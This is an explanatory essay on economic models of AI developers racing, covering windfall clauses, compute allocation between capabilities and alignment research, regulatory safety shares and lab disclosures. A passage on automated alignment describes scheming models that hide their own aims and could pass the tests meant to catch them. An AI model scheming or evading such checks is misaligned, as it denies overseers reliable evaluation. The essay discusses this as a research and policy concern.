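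Without a finish line, the danger may also never end. Gan counts hazard only until the end of the takeoff period, assuming that an AI that surpasses human scientists could, if still under control, help align its successors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can race forever when the danger is too low to make them slow down. At a constant hazard of 10 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe over fifty years is more than 99 percent. Arbel and Tokson describe military AI development as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. Their argument removes a reason to hurry, but it doesn't imply that an endless competition would be safer than a short race.

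### Promising to share extreme profits

If winning does bring an enormous prize, developers could agree in advance to make it smaller. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed doing this through a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extreme profits they earn to good causes. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the 2013 race model and asked under what conditions companies would sign it.

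In their version, the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs. A company therefore can't refuse to sign and still benefit from its rivals' pledges. If the winner has to give everything away, nobody gains by winning, so all the companies choose total safety. Before they know one another's capabilities, they do better by making this full pledge if

z ≤ 1 − expected payoff without a pledge

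where z, as before, is how bad they consider the donations compared with a catastrophe. The table applies this condition to races in which capabilities later become public.

| Companies | Enmity | μ | Risk without a pledge | Highest z at which companies sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 42% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 0.83 |

Companies are more willing to sign a pledge when the race is more dangerous, because they expect to gain less from a race without one. The five companies in the table would sign even if they considered the donations somewhat worse than a rival's victory.

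A leader may still want a pledge after everyone's capabilities are known, and it doesn't need to give everything away. If it would choose safety s without a pledge, the smallest pledge that leads it to choose total safety is

(1 − s) / (1 − zs).

The leader in the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, chooses a safety level of 0.25. If z is 0.4, a pledge of 83 percent makes total safety its best choice. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.67 because it trades a small chance of keeping everything for the certainty of keeping a little and supporting causes it partly values. A leader already far enough ahead to choose total safety gains nothing by signing.

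In Gan's model, unlike the 2013 model, a pledge works even if the labs place no value on the donations, because it reduces only the winner's extra reward. Giving away two thirds of the prize would make the remainder equal to the business that each lab keeps anyway, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

Bova and colleagues assume a single winner and suggest extending the model to several winners. If many developers share the profits from AI, none may earn enough to trigger the windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a developer with a decisive advantage may be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to make it pay. The clause is most useful between these extremes, where one company earns enormous profits but still has to obey a court.

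## How would racing developers divide automated research labour between capabilities and alignment?

A windfall clause makes winning less valuable, but each developer still decides how to use its computers. That decision matters more as AI systems take over research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, which speeds up its work. The same chips can run capabilities or alignment research, so a developer can shift effort between the two much faster than it could by hiring people.

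### What one more unit of computing power buys

In Gan's model, a lab at full speed gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, which here mainly means alignment research.

Suppose a lab considers moving one percentage point from capability research to alignment. The move is worthwhile if

survival gained × what the lab would lose in a catastrophe ≥ time given up × what that time is worth to the lab.

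Let A be the fall in cumulative hazard if all N labs made the move, and d the delay in months. A lab that moves alone removes only A/N of the hazard, so in Gan's notation the condition is

A/N ≥ d × [r + κ(N − 1)π/N]

where r is the discount rate, κ is the decisiveness of the contest and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Gan doesn't state this condition, because the paper keeps the safety share fixed, but it follows from the labs' payoffs.

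Most factors in other race models affect one of these terms. If only the leading system can cause a catastrophe, a follower's alignment work reduces the danger only if the leader uses the results. Liability increases a lab's losses from an accident, but only if the lab survives it. Speed is worth more in a close or decisive race and less under a windfall clause. Customers who pay for reliability offset part of what a lab loses by going slower.

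With Gan's baseline numbers, moving one point of labour from capabilities to alignment delays the lab by 0.11 months, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.3 percent. The move also cuts the industry's cumulative hazard by about 0.03, which raises the lab's expected payoff by about 3 percent, roughly ten times the loss from the delay.

Labs in this model would not choose a safety share of 5 percent if they could change it. Gan acknowledges that fixing the share matters a great deal. Customer services don't count in the labs' payoffs, so a lab that could choose its share would move the computing power it uses to serve customers into safety. The calculation above implies that it would also take computing power from capability research.

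Suppose labs had to leave customers their 45 percent but could divide the other 55 percent as they liked. Applying Gan's formulas to this case, which the paper doesn't consider, gives about 30 percent for safety and 25 percent for capability research. The risk of catastrophe would then be about 30 percent instead of 75 percent.

Gan's estimate is probably too optimistic about racing labs. Gan infers how much labs value speed by assuming that they put half their computing power into capability research and that the alternative, serving customers, earns them nothing. If serving customers is profitable, labs that give up those sales must value speed more than Gan estimates, and they would put less into safety.

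Labs may also think the danger is smaller. A lab that put the risk at full speed below about 12 percent, and valued speed as in the baseline, would not move even one more point from capability research to safety.

The 75 percent risk that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project is a judgement. Gan reports that Ryan Greenblatt gave the same figure in 2025 for a takeoff period with almost no safety effort. In the AI Futures Project's example, the risk falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. One cap the group suggests is 1 percent a month for each company. Three companies that each reached that cap every month for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42 percent.

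### Making every lab spend more on safety

If a rule raised every lab's safety share, the benefit would depend on how much the labs learned from the extra work. Gan assumes that

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

At the normal safety share of 5 percent, half of a lab's learning comes from studying the models it has deployed, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. A lab that raises its share fivefold, to 25 percent, therefore learns only ½ + ½ × √5, or about 1.6, times as fast. A year of learning at that speed cuts the later hazard to about 19 percent of what it would have been without that learning, compared with 36 percent at the normal share.

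| Safety share | Capability research by racing labs | Risk if labs race | Risk if research had stayed at 50% | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

The fourth column applies Gan's formulas to labs that don't change their speed, and the other figures are Gan's. Racing labs respond to the rule by moving computing power from customers into capability research, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. They do this because waiting another month removes less danger when labs have more safety knowledge, while a month's head start is worth as much as before.

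Even so, a safety share of 25 percent lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. Most of the remaining risk comes from speed, which a common rule would limit.

According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute for both customers and safety research. The minimum for customers could matter as much as the one for safety. If customers had to receive 45 percent and safety research 25 percent, labs could put at most 30 percent into capability research. By Gan's formulas, they would use all of it, and the risk would be about 36 percent instead of 54 percent. A minimum share for customers would therefore limit the pace of capability research, though regulators would have to check that labs weren't labelling such research as customer service.

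### If AI becomes better at alignment research

Automation could make each unit of alignment research more productive instead of adding more units. Gan represents this by multiplying the safety knowledge that labs gain each month.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if capability research stays at 50% | Capability research by racing labs | Risk if labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
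| 0.75 times baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

Faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. But if AI doubled the productivity of safety research, the risk would fall from 75 to 44 percent, even with labs racing as fast as the model allows.

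Labs also race faster when safety research becomes less productive, because they learn less by waiting. When safety research is very productive, they again have less reason to wait, because it has already removed most of the danger. A month of waiting is therefore worth most when safety research is moderately productive, and Gan's baseline happens to lie close to this peak for racing labs.

Developers acting together would speed up too, though racing labs use more of the gain for speed. When productivity rises by a quarter, the best common rule allows 0.22 percent of computing power for capability research instead of 0.06 percent. Some of the extra speed is therefore a sensible use of better safety research, even for developers that take into account all the danger to the industry.

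Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.3, racing was the only equilibrium when safety advanced at half the firms' maximum speed. If safety advances at 80 percent of that speed, pacing becomes an equilibrium too. Firms that moved from racing to pacing would eliminate the danger, but they could also continue to race.

The two models differ mainly in where danger begins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face no danger at or below the safety threshold, so when the threshold rises faster, pacing firms can speed up safely. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger at every level of capability but never removes it, so extra speed always cancels some of the safety gain.

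Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide if alignment research can produce methods that reliably control every system up to a certain capability. If the methods only make failure less likely, Gan's model is better, and regulators should expect developers to use part of any improvement to move faster.

Neither model lets a firm choose how fast safety improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold is the same for both firms, so if a firm could invest in raising it, its rival would benefit equally. Each firm would then be tempted to leave the work to the other. Labs in Gan's model don't have this temptation, because each lab's safety knowledge protects only its own systems. Publishing alignment findings would make each lab's work more useful to the industry, but it could also encourage labs to rely on one another's research.

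### If AI speeds up capability research more

Gan's baseline assumes that automation mainly benefits capabilities, since only capability research becomes ten times as productive during the takeoff period.

Suppose instead that the productivity of safety research also rose tenfold, increasing with capability in the same way. By Gan's formulas, labs that kept to the 18-month path would finish with just over twice as much safety knowledge as in the baseline, and the risk would be about 41 percent. Knowledge grows much less than tenfold because labs spend about 15 of the 18 months in the first half of the capability index, before their AI researchers are most productive.

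*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing reduces both the time and the labour available for safety research. If capabilities advance twice as fast, developers replace each generation of AI systems twice as quickly, so each generation has half as long to do safety research. Competition also draws human and AI labour away from safety. If a race halved both the time and the share of labour that went to safety, each generation would do a quarter as much safety research.

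Extra computing power can't easily replace the lost time if returns diminish as Gan assumes. A lab would have to raise its safety share from 5 to 45 percent to learn in 9 months what it would otherwise learn in 18. If it kept the share at 5 percent, it would finish with half as much safety knowledge, and the same final system would be more than twice as hazardous.

Short takeoff periods also strengthen the incentive to race. Gan repeats the calculation for different lengths, adjusting the hazard so that the risk at full speed is always 75 percent. If the full-speed takeoff period lasts 9 months, labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research and finish in 7 months. If it lasts 36 months, they put in only 33 percent and take 39 months. When the same total risk is spread over fewer months, each month is more dangerous, so saving a month avoids more risk. The safety knowledge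 gained by waiting barely changes with the length of the takeoff period.

Adding more AI researchers could reduce risk if alignment work scales with computing power. In Gan's main model, the rate of learning depends only on the share of computing power devoted to safety, so a lab with eight times as many chips learns no faster unless it changes that share. In a variant from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, part of the learning grows with the amount of computing power, and the risk at full speed falls from 75 to 59 percent.

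It matters whether anyone can check the results of automated research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI agents works with people to align the next, and people delegate more of the work as the agents improve. The programme produces an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming (hiding aims of its own). The programme depends on the first generation not scheming, and on steps between generations being small enough that each generation can do the extra research the next one requires.

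A race could push developers to take larger steps as well as leave them less time. Alignment research may also be harder to automate well than capabilities research, because a capabilities team can see whether a new model solves more problems, but a scheming model could pass the tests meant to catch it. A developer that measured both kinds of research by how many experiments its agents completed might wrongly think it was keeping safety and capabilities in balance.

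### Which work should give way, and when?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a regulator chooses the safety share for a single lab. The regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long each new capability can be delayed. Rivals appear only as the reason for the limit on delay, so the results show what a regulator might require rather than what racing developers would choose.

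In the main example, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. If all the computing power for extra safety work comes from those services and the shares of computing power stay constant, safety research rises from 5 to 14.8 percent of the total and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk to 51 percent with the same loss of services. This plan starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and returns to 5 percent about halfway through the capability index.

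Two considerations count against waiting for better AI researchers before doing alignment work. Early work protects against more of the danger ahead, and customers lose less from it when models are still weak and chips are relatively scarce. In Gan's calibration, the ratio of safety work to customer service should fall over time unless safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive during the takeoff period. Even that increase may not justify waiting.

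Taking computing power from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking the same amount from customers, because it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. But it delays the finished system, so customers wait longer for the chips that capability research would release. Capability research is the better source if customers could use less than about 64 percent of the lab's computing power once the takeoff period ends. If they could use more, they would lose too much from the delay, and it is better to reduce their services now.

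The answer also depends on how much of its computing power a lab already puts into research. Anthropic's prospectus implies that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. From those figures, Gan concludes that extra safety work should take resources from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be low enough to reverse the conclusion.

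Moving labour from capabilities to alignment can increase the danger if the alignment work produces no useful knowledge, because the lab then spends longer at each dangerous level without getting better at controlling its systems. In less extreme cases, the move still reduces the hazard, but by less than if the lab took the computing power from customers instead. Gan finds that this happens when safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline.

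Alignment research can also advance capabilities, for example if a method for supervising automated researchers makes them more useful. Gan finds that a regulator's uncertainty about how much safety work speeds up development matters more than its uncertainty about how productive safety research is, because safety work that speeds up development causes less delay and smaller losses for customers. A regulator that knew the size of this effect could require more safety work without adding to the delay or to customers' losses. In a race, a lab would also be more willing to do such work, but it might choose the projects that helped its capabilities most.

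### Wider and narrower leads

Automation could narrow the gaps between developers if they can all use similar automated researchers, or widen them if the leader keeps its best model for its own research. In the 2013 model, a narrower gap puts more pressure on the leader to cut back on safety. But a wider gap isn't always safer, because a follower that falls further behind may take more risks.

A lead is useful for alignment because the developer can shift resources from capabilities to safety without falling behind. Suppose one lab would finish in 18 months and its two rivals in 21. By Gan's formulas, the leader could cut capability research from 50 to 30 percent of its computing power and still finish level with them. Moving that computing power to safety would raise safety's share to 25 percent and cut the hazard from the lab's own research by about two thirds. Its chance of winning would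 fall from 38 to 33 percent. With Gan's payoffs, this would be a good trade, though a lab that thought the danger was much lower might prefer to keep its lead.

In Gan's model, a lab with twice its rival's computing power for capability research advances only 1.4 times as fast at the same level of capability. The advantage could be larger if extra AI researchers worked together well, or smaller if they mostly duplicated one another's work.

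Developers may also end up with different levels of safety because they invest different amounts in it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* outlines an extension in which a player that invests k in safety has an AI that is safe with probability

1 − e^(−λ(k)τ)

after τ years of research. The learning rate λ rises with investment, but by less and less. If one player's rate is 0.69 and the other's is 0.51, their chances of having a safe AI after a year are 50 and 40 percent.

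These probabilities match the earlier example, in which a player wanted to lead because it trusted its own AI more than its rival's. Tan's preliminary analysis suggests that differences in safety investment could create this motive even if both players judge the risks correctly. A careful developer could then respond to its own success at alignment by trying harder to deploy first. Tan leaves the full analysis of safety investment to companion work.

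In the models by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Jensen and colleagues, competing developers also choose how much to spend on safety. But they choose only once, so these models don't capture research that makes later research faster. A model that included both would need a race in which labs could adjust the share they spend on safety as their AI researchers improved.

### What developers disclose

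The best public evidence of how a developer divides its research is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It covers how much AI research and development the company's AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company uses its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety accounted for about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent. The two categories can overlap, so these figures don't show how the automated labour was divided between alignment and capabilities.

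By Anthropic's measure, its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That August figure was up from less than 1 percent in February, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Anthropic had Claude study how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then judged how automated it was, so the measure depends partly on the judgement of the systems it describes.

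Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research computing power, while Gan's 5 percent is a share of all computing power, including what serves customers. In Gan's baseline, research gets 55 percent of all computing power, including the 5 percent for safety. Safety's share of research is therefore about 9 percent, and Anthropic's estimate is about a third lower. Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate relies on approximate labels for a single week, and that the company manages its computing power as one pool instead of tracking each use separately.

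For other developers, Gan cites estimates of total research spending, which include an unknown amount of safety work. Research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. In a 2024 *Science* article, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

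In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The amount was fixed, so its share of the company's computing power would shrink as the company grew. If computing power quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, a fifth of the original amount is 5 percent of the total after one year and about 1 percent after two. In May 2024, according to Tan, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work.

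Using a small share of computing power for safety doesn't necessarily mean making little safety effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models. The share also leaves out human researchers' time. Whether to move more labour to alignment depends on what the next unit of labour would achieve. A lab that uses 6 percent of its computing power for safety could be neglecting valuable experiments, or it could be short of good ideas for them.
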